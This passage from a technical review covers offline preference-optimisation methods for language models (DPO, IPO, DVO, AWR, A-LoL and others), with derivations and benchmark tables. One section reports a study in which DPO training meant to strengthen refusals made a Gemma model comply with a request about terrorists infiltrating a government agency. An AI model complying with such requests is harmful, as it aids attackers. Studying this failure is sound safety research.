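Wang, Li and colleagues never train ReVal on a fixed log, so it is not an offline method. In the main experiments, each iteration generates 1,024 new responses, eight for each of 128 prompts, which replace the oldest responses in a store of 5,120. The model is then updated once on the new responses and once on a random draw from the store, so each response contributes to about two updates before it is discarded after five iterations. The full 650 iterations generate roughly 666,000 responses, more than four times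 the size of the logs Ji and colleagues used for Gemma.

The experiments compare ReVal with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used online method that measures each new response's reward against the average for its prompt. The scores are averages over seven mathematics and science tests.

| Method | DeepSeek distilled model, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.7 | 25.7 |
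| TBRM | 42.3 | 36.9 |
| GRPO | 43.4 | 38.4 |
| ReVal | **45.6** | **39.6** |

Developers should expect a much smaller speed-up from ReVal than the headline figure. When trained on a single problem that the model initially solved 10% of the time, ReVal reached 95% accuracy in 9 steps and GRPO in 33. The average speed-up across three such problems was 4.3 times. Repeated updates on a single problem are an ideal case for reuse, and the gain was smaller on the full dataset. With one response per prompt, ReVal needed 470 rounds of generation and a little over six hours, while GRPO needed 580 rounds and 7.5 hours. Even this setting favours ReVal, because GRPO depends on comparing several responses to the same prompt.

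ReVal appears to have the same weakness that Richemond and colleagues found in shared networks. Wang, Li and colleagues report that, with rewards of 1 and 0, wrong answers merely pulled the policy back towards the reference instead of making those answers less likely. The logits had probably not learned much of a value, because if the prompt's value had risen as it should, a wrong answer's reward would have fallen below it and the policy would have learned to avoid that answer. Subtracting the average reward of the new responses to each prompt improved the results, presumably because the average served as the baseline that the learned value should have provided. A log with one response per prompt can't provide this average. The learned value still contributed something, since training became unstable at the same setting of $\tau$ when the researchers removed it and kept the average.

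ReVal on the 7-billion-parameter model also stopped improving after about 200 steps unless the researchers periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. Resetting it every 200 steps worked best. A plateau is expected under the penalised objective, since training has nothing left to correct once the policy reaches the optimum, but each reset changes the objective. If training reaches the optimum each time, two rounds multiply the original probabilities by $e^{r/\tau}$ twice, which is the same as halving $\tau$, and three rounds are the same as dividing $\tau$ by three. The scores with resets therefore come from a much weaker penalty for leaving the original model than the stated $\tau$ suggests.

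## What DPO and IPO do with the value function

DPO and IPO don't need the value network that DRO-V, DQO and OREO use, because the soft value $V^*$ cancels when they compare two responses to the same prompt. This makes them simpler, and they need less compute. But $V^*$ also determines whether a response should gain or lose probability overall, and leaving it out causes some of DPO's best-known problems.

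### Where the value cancels

As before, $\ell_\theta(y)$ is a response's log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference policy. Write $\ell^*(y)$ for the same log-ratio under the optimal policy. The formula for the optimal policy then gives $r(x,y) = V^*(x) + \tau\,\ell^*(y)$ for any response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses:

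$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \big[V^*(x) + \tau\,\ell^*(y_w)\big] - \big[V^*(x) + \tau\,\ell^*(y_l)\big] = \tau\big[\ell^*(y_w) - \ell^*(y_l)\big].$$

$V^*(x)$ disappears in this subtraction. Substituting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, and using the policy in training in place of the optimal one, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\tau\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big).$$

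The value terms cancel only if both responses answer the same prompt. If the prompts differ, the difference between their values remains. With a single scored response, there is no second value term to subtract, so DRO-V needs a value network.

After training, $\tau\,\ell_\theta(y)$ is an implicit reward that estimates $r - V^*$ rather than $r$. In the running example, with $\tau = 1$, the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62 instead of 1 and 0. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove that subtracting $V^*(x)$ from any reward function gives an equivalent one of this form. Under this reward, the soft value of every prompt is zero. DPO's implicit rewards can therefore rank responses to the same prompt but can't show which of two responses to different prompts is better.

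The gradient shows what the missing value would have done:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-\tau h)\,\nabla_\theta h\big], \qquad h = \ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l).$$

DRO-V multiplies each response's gradient by $r - V$, which can be negative for both responses in a pair. DPO always pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, however good or bad they are. It gives both the same weight, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

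### Reading token values from a DPO model

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derive the same loss token by token. They include $\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)$ in the action value, so the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}\right).$$

This is the ordinary softmax that turns a language model's logits into probabilities, with $Q^*/\tau$ as the logits. Any language model's logits, multiplied by $\tau$, are therefore the optimal soft action values for some reward. The log-ratio of a single token is its soft advantage:

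$$\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

By path consistency, these advantages add up to the total reward minus $V^*(x)$, and $V^*(x)$ cancels between the two responses as before. DPO trains only the probabilities, which don't change if the same constant is added to every logit at a position. The logits therefore show how much better one token is than another, but not how good the text so far is.

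The accompanying theorem shows that, for any token-level reward, some policy has log-ratios that imply the same preferences and the same optimal behaviour. It does not guarantee that training on a finite log will find that policy. Training would find it with unlimited comparisons linking all possible responses, because the choices would determine the probability of every complete response, and these probabilities determine the probability of every token.

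A real log usually has one pair per prompt, and the loss depends only on each response's total log-ratio. Suppose two responses share their first 20 tokens and then differ for 100. The log-ratios of the shared tokens cancel, so this pair gives them no credit or blame. In the rest of the rejected response, lowering the log-probability of one token, such as a wrong number, by 10 gives the same loss as lowering all 100 by 0.1 each. Which happens depends on the network and on the other pairs. If a kind of error appears mostly in rejected responses, the updates that lower its probability accumulate, while updates to words common to both chosen and rejected responses roughly cancel.

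Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues give examples where this seems to work. They trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one. The trained model's log-ratios stood out at the changed words and stayed similar elsewhere. This is encouraging but only illustrative, because the researchers inserted obvious errors and did not measure overall accuracy.

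If the log-ratios are true advantages, searching for the most likely response under the DPO policy is equivalent to searching for the one with the highest penalised reward. In a test of this idea, beam search with five beams raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, probably because the wider search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

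### Inverse Preference Learning

At about the same time as DPO, Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, replaced the reward model with a Q-function for simulated robots. They rearranged the Bellman equation to express the reward in terms of values:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

IPL adds up these implied rewards over each of two short segments of behaviour and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry model, so the comparisons train $Q$ directly. It alternates updates to $Q$ with updates to $V$, using IQL's expectile loss for $V$ in the main experiments. A policy then learns to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on those with higher advantages.

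IPL still needs $V$ because two segments of robot movement usually start in different positions. With no discounting and deterministic transitions, a segment's implied rewards add up to its advantages plus the value at its start minus the value at its end. These start and end values don't cancel when two segments are compared. Two responses to a prompt start from the same text and have zero value after they end, so their value terms cancel. Hejna and Sadigh state that IPL reduces to DPO when each response is a single action.

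Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the rewards, so IPL's values can grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh therefore penalise the squares of the rewards these values imply. Without this penalty, the score on one hopping task fell from 73.6 to 10.4. DPO avoids the problem because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1.

On eight tasks with human comparisons, IPL averaged 79.2 and IQL with a separate reward model averaged 83.7. IPL was simpler, because it needs no separate reward model, and its results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2.

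### IPO's squared loss

IPO uses a win rate as its reward. Let $g(y)$ be the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to a random response from the behaviour policy. The penalised objective has the same form of solution as before, and the soft value cancels again:

$$\ell^*(y) - \ell^*(y') = \frac{g(y) - g(y')}{\tau}.$$

A developer could fit this equation with a squared loss if $g$ were known. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the label can replace $g(y) - g(y')$ in the loss without changing the best policy. The label is 1 if $y$ wins and 0 if it loses. Each logged pair then counts once in each order. With $h = \ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)$, the average of the two terms is

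$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h - \tfrac1\tau\big)^2 + (-h)^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

IPO regresses the gap in every pair towards $1/(2\tau)$. The proof requires both responses to come independently from the same behaviour policy. A log of several models' responses breaks this condition if raters only compare responses from the same model.

When raters disagree about a pair, some labels pull its gap up and others pull it down. If a share $p$ of raters prefer the better response, and no other pair affects the gap, the targets are

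$$h_{\text{DPO}} = \frac1\tau\log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad h_{\text{IPO}} = \frac{2p-1}{2\tau}.$$

The table shows both at $\tau = 0.1$, for two responses with equal reference probability.

| Raters who prefer the better response | DPO gap | IPO gap | Worse response's probability, DPO | Worse response's probability, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 | 0.017 | 0.27 |
| 73% | 9.9 | 2.3 | 0.00005 | 0.09 |
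| 99% | 46 | 4.9 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.007 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 | 0 | 0.007 |

Using the same $\tau$ for both methods exaggerates the difference between them, because DPO's target is four times IPO's when raters are almost evenly split. With $\tau = 0.4$, DPO's first three gaps would be 1.0, 2.5 and 11.5. The methods would then nearly agree on the first two rows and differ mainly when raters are close to unanimous.

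Most logs have only one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous. In small simulations with three possible responses, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that DPO ended up always choosing a response that had won all its comparisons, at every setting of $\tau$, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\tau$ was large. They argue that a separate reward model gives some protection against DPO's behaviour, because in practice its scores stay finite and the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference. A language model's policy is also less extreme than those in the simulations, because the model shares parameters between similar pairs whose labels may disagree.

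### One family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, or GPO, write both methods as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)\big],$$

where $f$ is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero. DPO uses $f(z) = \log(1+e^{-z})$ and IPO uses $(z-1)^2$. A third method, SLiC, uses $\max(0, 1-z)$ and stops pushing once the gap reaches $1/\beta$. (For IPO, this $\beta$ is twice the $\tau$ above. A developer who copies the value 0.1 from one formula to the other changes the target gap from 5 to 10.) The prompt's value cancels in every member of the family, so changing $f$ can't bring it back.

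Near the start of training, every smooth loss in the family with positive curvature at zero behaves much like IPO, with one term widening the gap and a quadratic term limiting it. The quadratic term covers only logged responses, as in DRO-V. Tang and colleagues found in summarisation experiments that this term tracked the KL divergence well when $\beta$ was large and poorly when $\beta$ was small.

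They also judged the summaries with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and the peaks were similar. The squared loss did best with $\beta$ around 1, while most of the others needed about 10. On this evidence, tuning $\beta$ matters more than choosing between DPO and IPO.

### Why chosen responses can lose probability

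DPO's loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. At $\tau = 0.1$, log-ratios of +2 for the chosen response and −8 for the rejected one give a loss of 0.31, and so do log-ratios of −2 and −12, even though the chosen response becomes about seven times more likely in the first case and seven times less likely in the second. Knowing $V^*$ would tell us which is right, because the optimal log-ratio is $(r - V^*)/\tau$.

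A fall can be correct, since the optimal policy gives both logged responses less probability if both are poor. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also show that the average log-ratio over the reference policy's responses is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative whenever the policies differ and is −0.12 in the running example. Developers often create the reference policy by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. This makes those responses typical of the reference policy, so their log-ratios should fall on average. On Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both responses fell after such fine-tuning, but the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero without it.

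The danger depends on which responses gain the lost probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts an example from *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), in which DPO training was meant to teach a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to refuse unsafe requests. When asked how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, the model refused before the training but could comply after it.

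That paper traces such failures to pairs whose responses are too similar in the model's internal representations. For example, if both responses are refusals with slightly different wording, pushing one down tends to push the other down too, and the lost probability can shift to compliant responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of others with similar meanings. With many pairs, updates from different pairs interfered with one another, which may be another reason why chosen responses lose probability.

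In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) find that the DPO loss itself can cause logged responses to lose probability. The original objective penalises departures from the reference policy on every response, but the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises them only on logged responses, so raising the probability of unlogged ones carries no penalty. Under this second objective, if some unlogged response has a reward at least as high as the logged ones, the best policy gives each logged response at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its probability under the reference policy. Real training may not reach this optimum, but nothing in the loss prevents it.

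### Remedies tested in 2025 and 2026

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty so that its minimum lies where the policy equals the reference. Their method, SquaredPO, divides each response's term $\tau\,\ell_\theta(y)$ in the DPO loss by $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. When a response's probability halves, the coefficient on its log-ratio doubles, so the rejected response's probability has to fall much less than under DPO. At $\tau = 0.01$, which they use in their experiments, DPO needs a log-ratio gap of 100 to bring the loss down to 0.31. SquaredPO reaches the same loss when the rejected response falls to 3.4% of its original probability and the chosen one stays unchanged.

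An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on Reddit summaries, and its outputs were compared with those of the starting model. χPO is an earlier variant of DPO with a stronger penalty.

| Passes over the log | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but a win rate of 51% means the model hardly improved. Chosen responses still lost probability, though less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing probability in all three later passes with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. Tuning $\tau$ for SquaredPO, or using a larger $\tau$ for DPO, might change the comparison.

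Other remedies constrain the chosen response more directly. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term designed to keep each pair's total probability constant, so that any probability the rejected response loses goes to the chosen one. This is sensible when the chosen response is good, but if both responses were bad, the optimal policy would reduce their total probability. *ACPO* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, puts most of the pressure on the rejected response. Under ACPO, the chosen response's implicit reward stayed fairly steady during training, whereas under DPO it declined after about 1,000 steps.

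Developers can also change the data. *Unintentional Unalignment* scores each pair by the similarity of its two responses' internal representations. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the loss of refusals, but a similar pair can be informative, for example when two proofs differ only in one wrong line. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) introduces MixDPO, which keeps difficult pairs but uses them for supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. On UltraFeedback, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, MixDPO beat two earlier remedies, one of which adds a likelihood term to the DPO loss.

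### Building pairs and margins from learned values

An explicit value function can restore some of the missing information before DPO or IPO training begins. In the simplest use, a developer scores several responses to each prompt, pairs the highest with the lowest, and drops pairs with nearly equal scores. With estimates of both the rewards and the prompt's soft value, the developer can apply a stricter filter and keep a pair only if the chosen response scores above the prompt's value and the rejected one scores below it. For those pairs, DPO pushes each response's probability in the direction that the optimal policy moves it.

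Both filters depend on accurate scores. Suppose eight responses are equally good and their scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest and lowest scores will differ by about 0.28 on average, so a filter that requires a difference of 0.2 will often keep a pair with no real difference. The stricter filter also requires the soft value, not the average reward. In the running example, a response with reward 0.55 is above the average of 0.5 but below the soft value of 0.62, so the optimal policy should make it less likely.

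Developers can also use values to build pairs of reasoning steps. They estimate the value after each of two possible next steps from the same partial solution, and label the step with the higher value as chosen. DPO then treats the partial solution as the prompt, and its value cancels. This assigns credit more precisely than comparing whole solutions, but ordinary logs rarely contain two continuations of the same partial solution. Developers usually have to generate them, so the training is no longer strictly offline.

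*Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared step pairs with whole-solution pairs on mathematics. Step pairs raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score on GSM8K from 82.7% to 87.7%. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 1.3 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics gained nothing.

Noisy value estimates can reverse the labels. If one step leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 50%, and a developer estimates each rate from ten completions, the worse step will get the higher estimate about a quarter of the time. The labels also depend on which model finishes the solutions.

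A third option is to keep the logged pairs and use values to set a margin $m$:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\tau[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)] - m\big).$$

Setting $m$ to the estimated difference in reward can count the same information twice. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the true difference is 1, plain DPO already has a target gap of 10 at $\tau = 0.1$, and adding a margin of 1 raises it to 20. With a single label per pair, the target is still infinite, and the margin only makes the gradient fade later.

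A squared loss avoids both problems. It regresses the gap towards $(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)/\tau$, where $\hat r$ is the estimated reward, so each pair gets its own target instead of IPO's constant $1/(2\tau)$. An error that shifts all of a prompt's reward estimates equally cancels, but if the estimated differences are twice as large as they should be, the target gaps are too.

### Direct Value Optimization

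Zhang and colleagues drop the pairs and regress on values directly. Their method, direct value optimisation (DVO), treats each reasoning step as an action and minimises

$$\frac12\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} - \big[r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)\big]\right)^2.$$

This is the equation behind OREO and DQO, but the values $\hat V$ are fixed before each round of policy training instead of being learned alongside the policy. Training then makes a step more likely if it raises the estimated value and less likely if it lowers it.

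The values come from Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends promising partial solutions, checks the final answers and averages the results back through the tree. In each of three rounds, the latest model ran up to 80 search iterations on each of 10,000 problems. Zhang and colleagues then trained on four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem. They describe DVO as offline, but it is not strictly so because every round generates new solutions. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and MATH.

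| Method | DeepSeek-Math, 7B | Llama 3, 8B | Llama 3, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.4 / 44.4 | 74.6 / 22.5 | 85.4 / 34.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 81.0 / 44.1 | 75.6 / 23.4 | 86.3 / 34.8 |
| DPO | 82.1 / 46.0 | 75.3 / 22.3 | 82.7 / 32.6 |
| KTO | 83.0 / 44.0 | 76.0 / 24.1 | 86.5 / 35.8 |
| DPO on step pairs | 82.0 / 45.7 | 76.6 / 23.3 | 87.7 / 36.7 |
| DVO | **85.2 / 47.6** | **80.6 / 26.5** | **90.7 / 40.3** |

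DVO beat the best alternative by 2.2 to 4.0 points on GSM8K and by 1.6 to 3.6 on MATH. On four tests of commonsense reasoning, it led by less than a point on three and did slightly worse than step pairs on the other. A version that treated the whole solution as one action did worse than the step-level version but still better than DPO. So some of the gain comes from using numerical values instead of preferences, and some from assigning credit to each step.

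The implicit rewards of correct solutions rose throughout DVO training but fell under DPO. They rose under DVO because its loss sets step targets that add up to a solution's final reward minus the prompt's value, and for a correct solution this total is positive whenever the prompt's value is below 1.

However, tree search doesn't estimate the soft value in the equation. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 40% of the time, rewards are 1 and 0, and $\tau = 0.1$. The soft value is 0.91, so the optimal policy makes correct solutions 2.5 times more likely, which brings their total probability to 1. If the plain success rate of 0.4 is used as the value instead, the target policy would have to make correct solutions about 400 times more likely, which is impossible. Tree search favours promising steps, so its averages should be somewhat higher than the plain success rate, but they need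 not equal the soft value. Training therefore ends in a compromise, as it does in DRO-V when the value is too low.

Other errors in the values mostly misplace credit. If the estimate after the third step is 0.1 too high, the target log-ratio rises by 1 for the third step and falls by 1 for the fourth. These errors cancel over the whole solution, but the policy still learns to favour the wrong step. An error in the prompt's value appears only once, so it doesn't cancel. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped noticeably with too few search iterations, and that more than 40 generally worked better.

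Another experiment took the targets from a value model trained by ordinary regression on final rewards. This is the version a developer could run on a fixed log, because a trained value model can score logged steps without new completions. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this version did worse than tree search.

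## Training on logged responses weighted by their advantage

With a value function, a developer can improve a model from logged responses using little more than ordinary fine-tuning. The developer trains the model to imitate the responses, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage, which is the response's reward minus the estimated value of its prompt. The model learns only from logged responses, so overestimated values for unlogged responses can't pull it towards them.

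### Deriving the weights

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from the penalised objective with one change. The penalty is for leaving the behaviour policy $\mu$, not the reference policy. With $A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$ for the advantage, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mu(y|x)\,e^{A(x,y)/\tau},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To bring a network $\pi_\theta$ close to this policy, they minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The only part that depends on $\theta$ is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ over responses from $\pi^*$. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$, but it equals $\mu$ times a known factor, so the same average can run over the log:

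$$L_{\text{AWR}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{log}}\Big[e^{A(x,y)/\tau}\,\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\Big].$$

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains on logged responses weighted by their advantage. It needs no importance weights. A developer who has action values for tokens can use $Q - V$ to weight each token separately.

Peng and colleagues drop $Z(x)$ from the loss, which multiplies all the weights for a prompt by the same factor. An error in the prompt's value also does this, so in AWR it only changes how much the prompt counts in training, whereas in DRO-V it distorts the balance between good and bad responses to the prompt. This difference favours AWR when the log has several responses per prompt. With one response per prompt, there is no balance to preserve, and errors in the value change which responses the model imitates most.

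Leaving the value out altogether is worse. At $\tau = 1$, a response with reward 9 would get about 1,100 times the weight of one with reward 2, even if each was only slightly better than usual for its prompt. In Peng and colleagues' simulated control tasks, removing the value noticeably hurt performance. With the value included, AWR trained on fixed logs of a million steps matched or beat the policies that produced the logs.

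The change of penalty matters when most logged responses are bad. In the running example, if nine out of ten logged responses are the worse one, AWR at $\tau = 1$ gives the better response a probability of 0.23, compared with 0.73 for the optimum around the reference policy. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.3 raises AWR's probability to 0.76. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) adds a second penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but it is an online method because it gets its rewards from an AI judge during training.

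### How a few responses come to dominate

Lowering $\tau$ has a drawback because the weights are exponential. Suppose a batch has eight responses with advantages of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1, −0.1, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.9.

| $\tau$ | Weight of the best response | Its share of the total weight | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 26% | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 8,103 | 95% | 1.1 |

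At $\tau = 0.1$, the model effectively trains on one response out of eight. If that response got its high reward because a rater made a mistake, the model learns the mistake. The weight also varies a lot from batch to batch, which makes the gradient erratic.

Peng and colleagues cap the weights for this reason. With a cap of 20, the top three responses at $\tau = 0.1$ would each get about 32% of the total. That is much steadier, but the response with advantage 0.4 now has the same weight as the one with 0.9.

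*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses gentler, linear weights. It multiplies each response's log-probability by its reward, which must not be negative, because this maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound replaces the importance weight $w$ with $1 + \log w$, so a response that has become ten times as likely counts as only 3.3 times as likely. The bound is exact only when the policy equals the behaviour policy.

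Linear weights also limit how much a model can improve from a fixed log. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse training that generates new responses only occasionally. Between rounds, the policy moves towards a fixed target, which is the last round's responses weighted by reward. Suppose a policy starts by writing two responses equally often, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. The first round's target gives the better response a probability of 60%, the second 69% and the third 77%. Strictly offline training has only the first round, so it stops at 60% however long it runs.

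### GOLD: more weight on likely tokens

GOLD, short for generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations, gives more weight to tokens that the model already finds likely. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, begin with importance weights. They don't know the behaviour policy, so they treat every logged response as equally likely, which makes the denominator a constant. They also use a separate weight for each token instead of multiplying along the response. What remains is

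$$\nabla J \approx \sum_t \max\big(u,\ \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\big)\,\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t),$$

where $\hat Q$ is an estimated return and $u$ is a small floor, at most 0.2 in their experiments. In practice the weight comes from a periodically updated copy of the policy.

A token with probability 0.9 therefore gets nine times the weight of one with probability 0.1. Pang and He wanted this weighting because their logs contained only human-written text, and they preferred a model that writes a narrow range of good sentences to one that covers everything people write. On question generation, GOLD raised a pretrained model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human-written answer, from 20.68 to 21.98. When an older model sampled from its 20 most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, its score fell from 14.13 to 10.08 with ordinary imitation training, but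 only from 16.06 to 15.38 with GOLD.

GOLD's weighting suits a log of uniformly good text but works less well on a mixed log. A response much better than the model's own is likely to contain tokens that have low probability under the model, and GOLD's weighting makes the model learn those tokens most slowly.

### A-LoL: dropping responses that fall below the prompt's value

In *Leftover Lunch*, Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) use the value to filter responses as well as to weight them. Their method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), treats the whole response as one action.

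1. Fine-tune a model on the logged responses. This becomes the reference policy.
2. Freeze it and add a small value network that reads its representation of the prompt. Have the reference policy write one response to each validation prompt, score these with a reward model, and fit the value network to the scores.
3. Compute the advantage of every training response, and discard those with negative advantage.
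4. Train the policy on the rest, drawing responses in proportion to their advantage.

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla L = -\mathbb{E}_{A>0}\left[A(x,y)\ \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

A response's total influence grows with the square of its advantage, because the advantage affects both the sampling and the gradient. A response with an advantage of 0.8 has sixteen times as much influence as one with an advantage of 0.2.

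The second step makes A-LoL, as published, not strictly offline, although it needed only 280 new responses. Fitting the value to logged rewards would require no new responses, but it would estimate the value of the behaviour policy instead of the reference policy.

The importance weight is also an approximation. It divides by the response's probability under the reference policy, not under the model that wrote it, on the assumption that the reference policy has learned to imitate the log. In the main experiment, a 52-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, and the reference policy had 7 billion parameters. Training collapsed without clipping. With $\epsilon = 0.9$, clipping keeps the weight between 0.1 and 1.9. About 66% of the raw weights were above this range and 23% were below it, so clipping set nearly nine in ten weights to one of the two limits.

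One variant clips a separate ratio for each token, and only 24% of these ratios fell outside the clipping range. A second variant sets the weight to 1, and a third replaces the weight with a KL penalty.

### The helpful-and-harmless comparison

Baheti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 143,000 conversations from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, in which raters had marked one of two responses as better. DPO used both responses, as did PRO, which extends DPO's loss to rankings and adds a likelihood term. The other offline methods used only the preferred responses, and A-LoL discarded about a third of these. Each method ran with three random seeds. A reward model larger than the one used in training scored the results.

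| Method | Test reward | Standard deviation | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 51.9 | 0.5 | 43.3 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 0.2 | 16.9 |
| PRO | 54.1 | 0.6 | 43.4 |
| GOLD, with a reward for the whole response | 54.5 | 0.3 | 44.2 |
| DPO | **58.6** | 0.8 | 66.7 |
| A-LoL, no importance weight | 56.4 | 0.6 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 0.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL, token weights | 57.6 | 0.5 | 40.1 |
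| A-LoL, KL penalty | 57.9 | 0.3 | 44.0 |

Most of A-LoL's gain comes from the advantages. Fine-tuning with advantages but no importance weight scores 4.5 points higher than plain fine-tuning, and the importance weight adds about one more point. DPO scored highest, but its responses were much longer than the preferred responses in the log, whose average length was 46.7, and its validation scores varied more between seeds.

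PPO's result is weak evidence about PPO in general, because its responses were very short and the researchers tuned its settings on a single seed. PPO also took about six times as long as the offline methods.

Human raters and GPT-4 then compared the outputs of DPO and three versions of A-LoL with the preferred responses in the log. They did not judge PPO, PRO or GOLD. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

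| Method | Safer, humans | More helpful, humans | Safer, GPT-4 | More helpful, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.5% | 47.8% | 60.2% | 41.2% |
| A-LoL | 46.7% | 53.5% | 68.4% | 53.8% |
| A-LoL, token weights | 63.3% | 49.3% | 73.2% | 54.7% |
| A-LoL, KL penalty | 53.5% | 48.9% | 66.2% | 45.4% |

The human comparisons are too few to separate the methods. Each safety figure comes from fewer than 50 of them, so it could easily be off by seven points. The GPT-4 ratings of helpfulness give a clearer result. With about 250 comparisons per method, the first two versions of A-LoL lead DPO by more than 12 points. GPT-4's ratings matched the human majority 72% of the time.

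Most of the discarded responses were worth discarding. Baheti and colleagues read the 50 with the lowest advantage and found 26 unsafe and two more inappropriate. They judged none of the other 22 to be of high quality. Raters had preferred each of the 50 to an alternative, so DPO would have raised their probability.

The filter also helped with poor data. When trained on Reddit comments that users had voted down, A-LoL discarded 48% of the log, and its token-weight version reached a total of 3.18 on five automatic scores, compared with 3.28 when trained on upvoted comments. The same scores had served as the reward, so the totals measure how well the method optimises them more than how good the generated comments are.

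### Same values, different policies

Snell and colleagues tested how much the policy extraction step matters. They took ILQL's best value function for the Visual Dialogue task with the yes/no penalty and turned it into a policy in three ways.

| Extraction method | Best score | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting token probabilities while generating | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| AWR | −5.96 | 2.82 |
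| GOLD | −7.58 | 0.61 |

At its best setting, AWR came fairly close to direct use, but it was about six times as sensitive to the settings. Snell and colleagues attributed this to erratic gradients from the exponential weights. GOLD was stable but did no better than fine-tuning on the best dialogues (−7.48). It may have kept favouring the yes/no questions that made up much of the log, because the model already gave them high probability.

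Direct use also draws on more of what the value network has learned, because it compares all the tokens in the vocabulary, while AWR uses only the value of the logged token at each position. But AWR never relies on the values of unlogged tokens, and it produces an ordinary language model that can generate text without a value network.

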